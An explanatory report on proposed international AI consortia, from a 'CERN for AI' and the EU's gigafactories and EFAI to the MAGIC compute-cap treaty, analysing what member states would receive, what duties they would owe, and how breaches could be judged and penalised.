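# Proposed international AI consortia that offer members shared frontier access

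## What is a shared-access AI consortium, and what could it ask of its members?

A shared-access AI consortium is a body through which several states jointly own, fund, govern or receive advanced artificial intelligence (AI), or the income from it. Most of the designs have not been put into practice. Since 2023, researchers, campaigners and officials have proposed a joint laboratory modelled on CERN, the European particle-physics centre; a multinational project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most mental work; an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites; deals among allies over the supply of AI chips; and funds to share out AI companies' windfall profits. Each would give member states something they could not easily get alone. The designs differ less in these benefits than in what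 members would owe in return.

Few states can build the most capable systems themselves. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. American companies produced 50 notable models in 2025 and Chinese companies 30, The Next Web (2026) reported from Stanford University's annual AI survey. Latecomers need more than money to catch up. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) found that chip production had come to limit new computing capacity, because additional factories take years to build.

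A shared-access AI consortium might recruit a country of ten million people with good universities, one mid-sized data centre and no chip industry. The country cannot train a leading model, but its hospitals and tax office would gain from using one, and its electricity company wants a model that can find holes in the grid's software before an attacker does. The consortium offers the country accounts on the best systems at a price it can afford. In return, the country must pass a law that makes large data centres report what they train, let foreign inspectors check those reports, and stop local traders from reselling chips to non-members. The government signs, and the electricity company starts using its account the following week. Two years later, the law is in force, but the inspectors are still waiting for visas and the customs office has never inspected a shipment. The consortium would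 then have to decide whether to restrict the country's access.

### Five terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Compute means the chips and data centres that train and run these systems. Engineers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes, known as FLOP.

Training produces model weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Whoever holds a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge. Under hosted access, the model stays on the provider's computers and users send requests over the internet, so the provider can monitor use and cut off access.

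An export control is a legal limit on supplying goods, software or services to foreign users. In June 2026, for example, the US government applied export controls to two hosted models.

### What a member could receive

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), sorts the possible benefits by their place in the chain from raw inputs to profits. The chain starts with development resources: compute, skilled people, data, and information about how to train models. Compute is the most flexible of these, since a recipient can use it to train a new model, adapt an existing one or run an application. States could pool it, much as they pool equipment at CERN, or pay for a recipient's time on a commercial cloud. But the resources depend on one another, so chips are of little use to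 a country without engineers to use them.

A consortium could also offer access to finished systems, through an application, an interface that lets other software send requests to a model, or a copy of the weights. Price is one obstacle to such access. In January 2025 ChatGPT Plus cost $20 a month everywhere, and Dennis and colleagues put the cost of a year's subscription at a fifth or more of average annual income in low-income countries. Another obstacle is that roughly a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access.

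Financial proceeds come at the end of the chain. Companies could pledge a share of profits above some threshold, governments could tax AI profits and increase their aid budgets, or a public fund could buy shares in AI companies and pay dividends across borders. Recipients can spend money on whatever they need most, including things unrelated to AI, but a payment alone doesn't reduce their dependence on foreign systems.

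A fourth benefit is a vote on the consortium's rules, which Dennis and colleagues discuss briefly as "sharing governance." They cite a United Nations count of membership in seven major AI governance initiatives outside the UN. The G7 countries, a group of seven rich democracies, belonged to all seven, while 118 countries belonged to none. A vote would also let a member influence what counts as breaking the rules.

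Dennis and colleagues find three motives for sharing, and each points to a different attitude towards members' duties. Two of them are reasons to keep conditions light. People who want to spread economic growth have little reason to ask for more than honest use of the benefit, and heavy conditions might shut out the countries that need it most. People who want technological self-determination, a country's ability to develop and regulate technology on its own terms, have reason to dislike conditions, because a ban on building rival models or an obligation to use one company's cloud would defeat the purpose.

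Most of the case for duties therefore comes from the geopolitical motive. A leading AI state might share to get other countries to follow safety standards, to strengthen common defences against cyberattacks and pandemics, or to gain partners against a rival. It might also hope to calm a race, since a country that expects a share of the gains has less reason to cut corners to win them. Sharing money is less likely to undermine that hope than sharing training methods. Dennis and colleagues point to models of AI competition in which shared technology narrows the gap between leader and laggard, which tempts the laggard to join a race it would otherwise have stayed out of.

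### Which benefits can a provider take back?

A provider can enforce a duty by withdrawing a benefit only if the benefit is of a kind that it can withdraw.

| Benefit | What the provider can do once a member shirks |
|---|---|
| Hosted access to a model | Switch it off within hours |
| Cloud compute | Cut or end it, since the chips never left the provider |
| Chips delivered to the member | Stop new shipments and support; the old chips keep working |
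| Model weights | Withhold the next model; the member keeps its copy |
| Training methods and skills | End further teaching; nobody can unlearn the rest |
| Money | Stop future payments |
| A vote | Suspend it, if the founding agreement allows |

The row on chips could change if engineers develop controls built into the hardware. Dennis and colleagues discuss such controls, which could limit how a recipient uses a chip after delivery, but say they need substantial further research.

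Hosted access has already been withdrawn and later restored. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic, an American AI developer, to stop all foreign nationals from using its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off all customers, including Americans.

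The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, and access returned in stages. The first clearance covered "certain trusted partners", as the commerce secretary called them in a letter described by Fortune (2026). By 1 July Fable 5 was back worldwide, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and Mythos 5 was back for a set of US organisations.

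No consortium was involved, and the foreign users had broken no promise. The lesson for a consortium is that a provider can cut off access, but not precisely. To suspend one member and spare the rest, the provider must establish which accounts belong to whom before the dispute begins.

The power to cut off members that shirk their obligations can also be used to coerce members that meet them. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country may build its public services around a foreign model, and the provider may then threaten to revoke access unless the country adopts some unrelated policy. If the provider reneges, the recipient may end up more vulnerable than if it had never received the offer. States can anticipate this risk. Stanciuc (2026), in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, described European allies who were demanding access to American models while building their own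 defence AI. The more they succeed in building their own, the less a threat to withdraw access will influence them.

Weights raise the opposite difficulty, since nobody can recall a copy from a member that shirks its obligations. That copy soon falls behind newer models, however. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reported in October 2026 that the best open-weight model for cyber tasks, one whose weights anyone may download, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. A member that loses hosted access can also fall back on such a free model, so in cyber capability a provider can take away only a lead of about half a year. Losing that lead may matter a great deal to an electricity company under attack but little to a tax office.

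### What a member could owe

A late-2024 article from the Carnegie Endowment, another Washington think tank, describes a "strategy of leverage" in which the United States would trade chips and model weights for commitments from the countries that want them. The possible commitments listed there and in GovAI's paper can be ordered from least to most burdensome.

The lightest duty a consortium could ask of its members is to pay a subscription or a share of the building costs. Missed payments show up in the accounts, so finding them doesn't require inspectors. Even so, governments often fail to pay what they have agreed to. The UN asks rich countries to give 0.7% of national income in foreign aid, but Dennis and colleagues note that only five of 31 countries exceeded that figure in 2023.

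A consortium could also require its members to adopt domestic safety measures, such as reporting AI accidents, protecting model weights from theft, setting up a national institute to test models, or holding their companies to a common code of conduct. Laws requiring these measures are easy to pass but harder to enforce against a favoured national company, and outsiders can read a law far more easily than they can tell whether it is enforced.

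Admitting inspectors closes part of that gap. They might walk through a data centre or rely on technical checks, such as a cloud company's analysis of whether a customer's workload looks like the training of a high-risk model. Either way, the member gives up some secrecy and sovereignty.

Export controls go further, because they restrict a member's dealings with the rest of the world. The member must refuse profitable sales and monitor its resellers, perhaps with identity checks on data-centre customers and a registry of where each advanced chip is. Weak enforcement may be visible in trade data. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, a gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Epoch's median estimate is that smuggling across all routes had brought China the equivalent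 of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI compute. The wide uncertainty range, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, suggests how hard it is to check whether members are enforcing the controls.

The most demanding duty is to act against violators by suspending a fellow member's access, ending trade with an offender, or joining sanctions. The state that acts carries the burden and risks retaliation, while everyone benefits from the added safety.

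The ranking is a rule of thumb. A country with no AI laboratory gives up little by admitting inspectors, and a country whose ports depend on re-exports might prefer almost any other duty to export controls. The demands could also extend beyond AI. The Carnegie article lists some that a US government might add, among them distance from the Chinese company Huawei, support in UN votes and access for American forces. Cullen O'Keefe, a legal researcher whom it quotes, wants conditions "narrowly tailored to prevent global catastrophic risks from frontier AI". There are good practical reasons to keep them narrow. A provider that asks for too much because it overestimates how scarce its technology is will lose the deal, and perhaps the partner, to a competitor. A long list of unrelated demands also makes it easy to accuse any member of some failure.

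### Free-riding and conditionality

To free-ride is to enjoy a shared good while leaving others to pay for it. Suppose three states agree to keep AI chips from a buyer they all fear. Policing its own traders costs each state $6 million a year in customs staff and lost sales. Each state that does so prevents $3 million a year in damage to each of the three, itself included. A state's net gain or loss therefore depends on what the other two do.

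| The other two states | The state does its share | The state shirks |
|---|---|---|
| Both do their share | +3 | +6 |
| One does its share | 0 | +3 |
| Neither does | −3 | 0 |

In every row, the state is $3 million better off if it shirks. But if all three shirk, each gets nothing, although each could have had $3 million. Dennis and colleagues describe the same collective action problem in AI safety standards: states may gain as a group from following the rules, but each has a reason to ignore them.

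If the consortium gives every state model access worth $5 million a year regardless of conduct, the access adds $5 million to both columns, and a state still gains by shirking. If only states that do their share get access, it adds $5 million to the left-hand column alone. When the other two states comply, a state that does its share then gets $8 million and a state that shirks gets $6 million. A rule that a member keeps a benefit only while it performs a stated duty is called conditionality. It works here because the access is worth more than the $3 million a state saves by shirking. The access would have to be worth even more if shirkers often escaped notice.

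A shared-access AI consortium combines safety from a dangerous buyer with access to models. A state benefits from the safety whether or not it helped, so nobody can withhold it as a punishment, but the consortium can give model access to some states and not to others.

Conditionality has its own weakness because members have to enforce it. If one of three member states shirks, the other two must cut off a neighbour and a customer, and each would rather the other did it. The free-riding that the rule was meant to cure then reappears in enforcement. An agreement can reduce this problem by making suspension automatic unless members vote to stop it, but it then depends heavily on whoever reports the breach.

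The provider may also fail to keep its commitments. Dennis and colleagues expect recipients to doubt the promises of leading AI states, since international commitments often lack strong enforcement. If a country opens its data centres to inspectors and the promised access never comes, it cannot easily undo the exposure of its secrets.

Four questions clarify these matters in any proposal. One example is a plan that G7 leaders discussed in June 2026, days after the order to Anthropic. The Jerusalem Post reported in *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models* that the United States would let selected "trusted partners", which might be countries or companies, use advanced American models.

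1. What does a member get? The partners would get use of the models, chiefly to strengthen their defences against cyberattacks.
2. What does it owe? The diplomats who described the plan mentioned no duty. "Trusted" implies some standard of conduct, but a partner cannot perform a duty that nobody has stated.
3. Who judges whether it has performed? Washington controlled access, so the judge would presumably be the US government. Anthropic complied with the June order but disputed the grounds for it, and asked for a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A foreign partner would have at least as much reason to ask for one.
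4. What does it lose if it has not? It could lose access within hours. That threat rewards good conduct only if a partner that keeps its word can count on keeping its access too.

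## What would members of a "CERN for AI" receive and owe?

Twelve European countries set up CERN in 1954, when their best physicists were leaving for the United States and none of them could match American or Soviet research alone. Hoos and Irgens, who sit on the board of CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories, think Europe is in a similar position with AI today. Unlike CERN, though, where physicists publish what they find, a frontier AI laboratory may have to keep its best work from most of the world.

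### How CERN works as a club

Under CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), each member state has one vote on the governing Council, however much it pays. Most decisions require a simple majority. Approving the budget requires a two-thirds majority of the states voting, and admitting a new member requires the consent of every existing one.

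Every three years, CERN's Council sets a scale for members' dues based on each state's average net national income over the three latest years with statistics. It can cap any one state's share of a programme's cost and reduce the dues of a poorer country. A state that joins late also pays towards the machines already built, and its payment lowers the other members' dues. This removes much of the incentive to delay joining until others have paid for construction.

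CERN's members owe little besides money. They must make it easy for scientists and technical information to cross borders, but a state may withhold information if it considers its release contrary to its security interests. They must also leave CERN's staff free of political pressure. The convention doesn't provide for inspections or set export rules. Inspectors would have little to look for, because CERN does no military work and must publish its results or otherwise make them generally available.

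A member that stops paying loses its vote once its debt exceeds its dues for the current year and the previous one. If the dues are €10 million a year, a state can miss two full payments and still vote, but not three. The suspension is automatic, so members don't have to vote to suspend another member. Two-thirds of all members can lift it if they accept that the state fell behind for reasons beyond its control.

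Two-thirds of all members can vote to expel a state that fails to fulfil its obligations, which would have meant eight votes among the twelve founders. The convention does not list specific offences, and it provides a milder penalty only for unpaid dues. Disputes between member states over the convention's meaning go to the International Court of Justice if the Council cannot settle them.

A state expelled from CERN could still read its papers, but it would lose its seat and its part in the exchange of scientists, who come from all over Europe, work there for a while and take what they have learned home. Hoos and Irgens count this exchange among CERN's main strengths.

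### Four designs for AI

The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI*, published in early 2025, is the most detailed European version. The Brussels think tank proposes a public laboratory for trustworthy general-purpose AI and estimates that its first three years would cost €30–35 billion, including about €25 billion for data centres. The founders would be the EU states, their neighbours in the European Economic Area, Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Representatives of the member governments would sit on the main board, advised by two panels of independent experts, one on whether the laboratory was keeping to its mission and the other on scaling up and releasing models.

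A second plan is for "bridge powers", countries that have researchers, data and some chips but cannot sustain frontier development alone. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the American share of the world's AI compute at about 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at 5%. Its chart of computing clusters in October 2025 shows the equivalent of 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips in the United States and 79,000 in the other six G7 countries combined. A database of clusters will miss many chips, but the omissions would have to be very lopsided to explain a gap of nearly fourteen to one.

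They argue that pooling helps because training a model costs the same however many countries use it. They project that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025. They don't expect the partnership to match American spending, but hope it can stay near the frontier by choosing its research well. As an example, they point to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that came close to the leading models at lower cost.

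Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, sketches a project with wider membership in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*. Many countries and companies would pool their resources in one civilian project, which would in time become the leading AI developer. The project would first secure its chips and data centres against theft, then agree on a safety plan, scale its systems well beyond human intelligence, and finally distribute the benefits. The United States would lead at first, but Brundage hopes that every country, including China, would eventually take part.

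The Frontier AI Collaborative, which a group of researchers proposed in 2023, could buy access to models from existing developers and pass it on, rather than train any itself. Gavi, the vaccine alliance, does something similar when it negotiates bulk contracts with drug companies on behalf of poor countries.

### What members would receive

In the Centre for Future Generations' design, access would narrow as the models grew more dangerous. Anyone could download the early ones. Once open release became too risky, qualified companies would get the weights under licence in exchange for funding the laboratory's programmes. The laboratory would keep the most dangerous models on its own computers and give customers hosted access. Full members would have a vote and could work on the most sensitive models. Partial members would pay less and receive cloud-based products, along with research that raises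 no security concern.

This sequence affects the value of membership. While anyone can download the models, non-member countries get the same files as members. Members get exclusive use of models only after the laboratory starts restricting them. Even then, the laboratory cannot recall a licensed copy, so it fully controls the benefit only at the hosted stage.

Brundage proposes several kinds of access: rationed use of the best system over the internet, freer use of weaker versions, copies of weaker models inside secure data centres, and some open release. He wants the whole world to benefit, including countries that take no part, because superhuman AI would expose everyone to its risks. He also expects the promise of access to persuade countries to join. But the more benefits the project gives outsiders, the less a country gains by joining, apart from a say in the project's decisions.

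Abecassis and colleagues propose a partnership that would guarantee its members cheap access to the models they build together. They expect this access to help members' companies, public services and armed forces, so the partnership would not share CERN's ban on military work. The founders would decide whether to license the models, host them or release them openly. Abecassis and colleagues argue that countries should pay for this rather than rely on good, free open-weight models, because some licences forbid most military uses and the governments of leading AI states may block further open releases once the models become dangerous enough. Open models would then fall further behind when countries most needed them.

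The Frontier AI Collaborative would set prices that poorer countries could afford. It would also have to pay for education and infrastructure, since a country with neither could make little use of its access. The proposal leaves open whether this would do more good than other kinds of development aid.

### What members would owe

Members of the bridge-power partnership could contribute money, chips, data or people. Abecassis and colleagues suggest that each member's access and licensing rights should depend on how much it contributes, and cite CERN's proportional contributions as a framework. But CERN's convention bases each state's contribution on its income, and a state's benefits don't depend on how much it pays. A poor member of CERN pays little, yet has the same vote as a rich one and can read the same results, whereas a poor member of the bridge-power partnership would probably get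 less than a rich one.

The Centre for Future Generations proposes a laboratory whose full members would pay substantially more than partial members. Full members would also have to protect sensitive technology and meet criteria set in advance, which might include democracy, human rights and the rule of law. The think tank also wants long commitments and cites CERN, whose members it says commit for at least seven years. But that minimum expired in 1961, seven years after CERN's convention took effect. A member can now give notice and leave at the end of the following financial year, unless it has joined a programme with a longer minimum term.

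Countries and companies in Brundage's project would increase their contributions in turns. Company A might commit 1% of its compute, company B would match it, A would then go to 3%, and so on. Because each step is small, A would lose little if B stopped. Brundage would combine this with an assurance contract, under which nobody's obligations begin until enough others have signed.

Under these three plans, members' main duties are to contribute resources and protect the technology, and the European plan adds political entry criteria. None of the plans requires members to admit inspectors at home, pass safety laws or police chip exports. Brundage leaves open whether members could run rival frontier projects. MAGIC, a proposed consortium with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI, would forbid them.

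Of the four designs, the Frontier AI Collaborative comes closest to making access conditional on a country's conduct. The proposal speculates that access to the Collaborative's technology might be a reward for joining a system of AI governance. A country might agree to regulate AI more strictly, or to limit military AI, and get the models in return. A separate organisation would set the standards and perhaps check compliance. The proposal doesn't specify which laws would be strict enough or how often anyone would check them.

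### Who judges a breach, and what does the member lose?

| Design | Who would judge | What the member would lose |
|---|---|---|
| CERN | The other member states, by a two-thirds vote | Its vote if it falls far behind on dues; its membership for any failure |
| Centre for Future Generations | Unsettled; probably the board of member governments | Its vote, sensitive technology or, in serious cases, its membership |
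| Frontier AI Collaborative | Perhaps a separate governance body | No stated penalty after admission |
| Brundage | Nobody named | No stated penalty |
| Abecassis and colleagues | Nobody named | Some access, if it contributes less |

Only the European design includes graduated penalties. The serious breaches it describes are passing technology to outsiders without permission and deliberately obstructing the laboratory's mission. A government that let its own companies ignore AI safety rules might not have committed either. Politicians from other member states would judge the case, and they may need that government's vote on other matters. The think tank also suggests that strategic decisions should require a supermajority of the full members and a supermajority of the founders. If expulsion counted as a strategic decision, a minority of founders could block the expulsion of an ally.

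Brundage focuses more on limiting the damage a bad member could do than on punishing it. The project would divide its technical secrets among separate teams, so that a leaker or defector could take only some of them. He is not sure this would work, since too much secrecy inside the project might destroy outsiders' trust in it. He also worries that a state with a secret AI programme could join and then vote for delay while its own engineers catch up. Such a state could pay every bill on time and still be the most harmful member. He tentatively suggests letting people chosen by lot make some of the decisions, which would weaken the state's vote but not remove it from the project.

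Among bridge powers, a member that contributes less would get less. This rule addresses late payment well enough, but not a state that pays in full and leaks the model weights. Abecassis and colleagues see an advantage in having many members, because members with different interests would find it hard to agree to withhold the technology from others. That protects members from arbitrary exclusion, but it would also make it harder to penalize one that broke the rules.

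The proposed Frontier AI Collaborative would exclude states likely to use AI for non-peaceful ends, or make participation in the governance system a precondition of membership. A condition of entry gives a government a reason to pass a law before it joins, but not to keep the law in force afterwards. For that, the Collaborative would need to check again after the state joins and be willing to stop its access.

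### Published physics and withheld models

CERN can manage with weak sanctions because a member that shirks does little harm. If a state falls behind on its dues, the others have to cover the gap or build more slowly, but nobody outside CERN is in danger. A member of a frontier AI laboratory that let its copy of the weights leak would expose every other country to the consequences, and expelling that member would not undo them.

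An AI laboratory needs security clearances, classes of membership and rules on who may see what, all of which CERN's founders left out. These make the members less equal and make it harder for a member to know what it is paying for. A physicist from any country can read CERN's results, but a partial member of an AI laboratory has to trust full members' accounts of models it can't examine. Brundage proposes keeping the weights secret and being open about nearly everything else, including security incidents, who can change a model's behaviour and how the project makes decisions.

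Secrecy does help with enforcement, because a frontier laboratory can threaten to withhold its product from a member that shirks its duties, a penalty CERN cannot impose. The CERN analogy therefore makes the duties of an AI club look lighter than they would have to be, and it obscures the club's best means of enforcing them.

The CERN analogy fits better when a project produces knowledge that everyone should have. CERN was the model for the AI Safety Project, a separate body proposed alongside the Frontier AI Collaborative to study how to make AI systems reliable and hard to misuse. It could publish its safety findings worldwide and license commercially valuable inventions cheaply to members. It would still have to keep some secrets, because its scientists would need access to companies' most advanced models and might copy them.

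CERN also changes its rules slowly. Every member has to accept any amendment to its convention, and the amendments that the Council recommended in December 1967 did not come into force until January 1971. An AI laboratory could go through several generations of models in that time. Partly for speed, the Centre for Future Generations rejects a treaty in favor of a Joint Undertaking, a legal form that the EU uses for research partnerships with companies. EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking that runs Europe's shared supercomputers, was operating ten months after it was proposed. But it had only 36 staff in 2023, and attributed its hiring problems to having few administrators and to the difficulty of recruiting rare specialists.

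### What the EU has set up

Ursula von der Leyen first promised a "CERN for AI" in July 2024, while seeking a second term as president of the European Commission, according to Science|Business' *EU's AI science plan gets mixed reception*. The Commission has since linked the phrase to two programmes.

One is a set of "gigafactories", data centres with around 100,000 advanced chips each. According to the Commission's plan, quoted in AIwire (2025), they were inspired by "the ambition that underlies CERN". On 30 July 2026 the Commission invited bids to build about seven, with a deadline of 12 November. It hopes to attract €20 billion of private investment, in addition to up to €10 billion of public money (Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November*, 2026). Industry will lead the projects, and the intended users include start-ups, larger companies, universities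 and public authorities (ERA Portal Austria, *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*, 2026). These users are customers of a computing service, and renting computing time does not make a state a member of a consortium. Abecassis and colleagues had counted on five gigafactories delivering more than 100,000 chips each by 2027, a date that now looks very hard to meet.

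The other programme is RAISE (Resource for AI Science in Europe), a virtual institute that links existing centres. It began with a €107 million pilot (ERA Portal Austria, 2025). The Commission has also promised €600 million to buy researchers time on the gigafactories (European Commission, *Commission launches Resource for AI Science in Europe*). In October 2026 seven companies and foundations, including Nvidia, Mistral and Google DeepMind, made the first pledges of outside support. Such pledges can include models, computing time and data, and donors must show sustained support for science beyond their direct commercial interests (The Brussels Times, *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research*, 2026).

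Neither programme is a laboratory that builds frontier models. The European Commission announced a separate competition for that in February 2026, in *Turning strategy into action* (2026), and will fund a single project.

Hoos and Irgens accuse the Commission of "playing with words". In their view, CERN succeeded because it had six things:

- a treaty
- independence from industry, from any single government and from bodies such as the Commission, with public money only
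- a scientific delegate as well as a political one from each country
- stable funding over decades
- a concentrated site
- a flow of scientists back to their home countries

The gigafactories depend on private investors, and RAISE has no central site, so the complaint is fair on those points. But Hoos is not neutral, since he also signed the plan for bridge powers. The Centre for Future Generations' proposed laboratory would not fully meet the list either, because it would take private money and have no treaty. The centre has a separate objection to the Commission's strategy for AI in science, set out in *the RAISE trilemma* by Max Reddel, its director for advanced AI. Reddel argues that the Commission is trying to do too many things at once and should choose between giving academics compute, setting up an agency for high-risk research and building a true frontier laboratory.

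Seven European countries launched EFAI, an AI research laboratory, in Paris on 2 December 2026. The Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) called the launch historic. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026) describes EFAI as a non-profit with computing time from public machines and €800 million in private pledges over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the initial funding at over €1 billion and expects work to begin in the second quarter of 2027.

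EFAI is closer to CERN than the gigafactories or RAISE are, because a group of states is founding a laboratory together, although its private pledges would fail Hoos and Irgens's test of public funding. Its budget of about €1 billion is roughly a thirtieth of what the Centre for Future Generations thinks necessary for three years, and less than half of the $2.8 billion that Abecassis and colleagues project for one leading training run in 2027. With that budget, members can expect good research and perhaps some specialised models, but they will still have to get the most capable systems from somebody else.

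## How would a multinational AGI project bind its members?

EFAI's members will share a laboratory while American and Chinese companies keep building stronger models. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* predicts that such a laboratory will stay two or three generations behind unless the others pause. A multinational AGI project would make them pause by requiring each member to ban rival projects at home, so that members would build AGI together, if at all. That is a far heavier obligation than paying dues to CERN, and a government would accept it only if it trusted the other members to keep the ban too.

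### One laboratory and a ban everywhere else

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a single laboratory with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI. It would work like this:

1. States sign a treaty that reserves the largest training runs for the laboratory. The suggested limit for everyone else is 10²⁴ FLOP, a one followed by 24 zeros.
2. Each signatory orders the cloud companies on its territory to block any run above the limit. This should need no new monitoring at home, since cloud companies already track the size of their customers' jobs.
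3. The signatories check each other's enforcement.
4. They also keep a directory of AI chips, and deny chips, chip designs and chip-making equipment to any state that has not signed or does not comply.
5. The laboratory starts with models about as capable as GPT-4 and tries to make them provably safe. If it succeeds, it slowly builds stronger ones. If it fails, it stops and waits for a breakthrough.
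6. The signatories share the results, beginning with scientific discoveries.

A companion paper, *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), adds a middle tier in which companies could train fairly large models below the limit if they showed a national regulator that the risk was acceptably low. MAGIC would certify the regulators.

An Nvidia H100 chip running at 40% of its top speed does about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so a thousand of them would reach the limit in about a month. In 2023 the number of organisations to police still looked small. Hausenloy and colleagues quote a guess by Lennart Heim, a compute researcher, that perhaps 30 could gather enough chips to train a leading model.

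### A limit that the leading models have passed

The limit of 10²⁴ FLOP was out of date when it appeared. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) puts GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022, at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and Meta's Llama 3 at 4 × 10²⁵, which are 20 and 40 times the limit. GPT-3, from 2020, would have been legal, but the leading models of every generation since GPT-4 have exceeded the limit. Belfield expected the generation after GPT-4 to use between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP.

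Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, drafted a treaty with the same limit. Each state would have to prohibit the training, deployment, possession and use of any system above it. A country that ratified the draft today would have to take away tools that its hospitals and tax office already use, and find a way to delete the copies of Llama 3 that people have downloaded. Hausenloy and colleagues expected MAGIC to leave most AI development alone, including narrow systems for medical imaging or fraud detection. It still might, but the treaty would forbid the general-purpose models that most people now think of as AI.

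Scher, Abecassis and colleagues try to avoid this problem in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their agreement would halt dangerous advances but preserve access to current, safe applications. Raising MAGIC's limit to spare existing models would be simpler, but it would weaken the ban, because engineers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. If the compute needed for a given performance fell by two-thirds each year, a month-long run on 37 chips could match one that had needed a thousand chips three years earlier. Hausenloy and colleagues foresaw this and wanted the limit to fall over time. But a falling limit would bring many more data centres under inspection and make the ban more burdensome for each member.

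The draft treaty counts only 32-bit operations as FLOP, but developers now do most of their training in 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic. A company's lawyer could therefore argue that very little of an enormous training run counts as FLOP.

### The chip embargo

MAGIC ties benefits to duties most strongly through its export controls, which would deny chips to a member that violates the treaty just as they would to a state that never joined. By contrast, the Frontier AI Collaborative's entry conditions would give a state little reason to keep its promises once it had joined.

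An embargo works slowly, however. Chips that a member has already received keep working, and a government that planned to cheat would stock up first. Smuggling would also help such a government. By Epoch AI's median estimate, the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 would be enough for hundreds of simultaneous runs at MAGIC's limit.

Few members could impose the embargo. As Belfield describes the supply chain, American firms design the chips and run the largest clouds, and most of the steps in between depend on companies in the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan and above all Taiwan. Those governments could hurt almost any offender. But if the offender were the United States, they would have to cut off their best customer, and the East Asian governments would be acting against the country they rely on for defence against China. The threat of an embargo would therefore constrain the United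 States, the member most able to build AGI alone, much less than it would an ordinary member.

Miotti and Wasil add other inducements, including technical expertise from MAGIC for states that join and sanctions to pressure others to join. They also say that signatories must bear the burden of proving their compliance. But Miotti's draft treaty has no export-control clause, so a state could comply with every article and still sell chips to a known violator.

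### Who would find a breach?

Hausenloy and colleagues make the signatories responsible for verifying one another. In a footnote, they suggest inspecting hardware, perhaps inside data centres, or testing models after development, without specifying who would rule on the findings. They say they have not worked out the rules for enforcing the ban or asked whether it is politically feasible. Under Miotti's slightly more detailed draft, each state would report the location and size of its large concentrations of AI chips, investigate credible threats, and tell the UN Security Council about anyone it suspected of developing highly dangerous systems. Independent evaluators could enter a country only under a protocol the parties would negotiate later. Later talks would also have to create the agency that verifies compliance. If two states disagreed about what the treaty meant, they would negotiate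 or agree on another peaceful method.

Suppose a cloud company in a member state lets a favoured developer run a computing job five times over the limit. The company knows and the government probably does too, but neither has much reason to tell anyone. A foreign intelligence service notices the electricity use, and its government complains to the Security Council, where the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France each have a veto. The offending state is one of the five or an ally of one, so a veto can block any action. Each chip-exporting country must then decide by itself whether the offender is "non-compliant", and its own companies will lose sales if it decides so.

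*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, suggests a council for political decisions, a scientific commission, an agency to set standards and monitor states, and a way to adjudicate disputes. Only a joint laboratory would be allowed to develop very high-risk AI. Miotti and Wasil's plan would instead have a single organisation do the most advanced research, set the limit on everyone else's and certify the regulators. That organisation could lower the limit to protect its own monopoly, and no outside body could overrule it.

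How the ban would come about is just as uncertain. Hausenloy and colleagues imagine the United States and a few other countries banning large training runs at home first, then turning those bans into a treaty. In Miotti and Wasil's timetable, most of the major AI powers would have signed a treaty within a year of Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, but the year passed without one. Each country has good reason to wait for another to act, because the first to do so would hold back its own companies while rival countries' companies kept going.

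Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Montreal Protocol, under which governments phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The precedent is encouraging, but refrigerator manufacturers could switch to a safer chemical. Under MAGIC, a company that wanted a leading general-purpose model would have no comparable substitute until the laboratory finished its work.

### Many signatories, few researchers

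Hausenloy and colleagues propose broad participation in the moratorium but narrow participation in the most advanced research, because a ban works better when more countries join it and a secret is safer when fewer people know it. The laboratory would choose scientists for their expertise, after security and conflict-of-interest checks, and would try to represent different countries. Their work would be compartmentalized and done on computers with no internet connection, and they would face prison for leaks. Research would need vetting even before it went to colleagues in signatory countries, because a technique for getting the same performance from a smaller model might be safe in the laboratory but dangerous if somebody elsewhere applied it to the largest models.

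Most members would therefore not have access to frontier AI in the ordinary sense. They would receive what the models produced, but no copy of the weights and no guaranteed accounts on the laboratory's best models. Hausenloy and colleagues expect these outputs to start with work like AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, and perhaps to lead to medical breakthroughs. If general-purpose systems ever proved safe enough to deploy, members would also share the economic gains.

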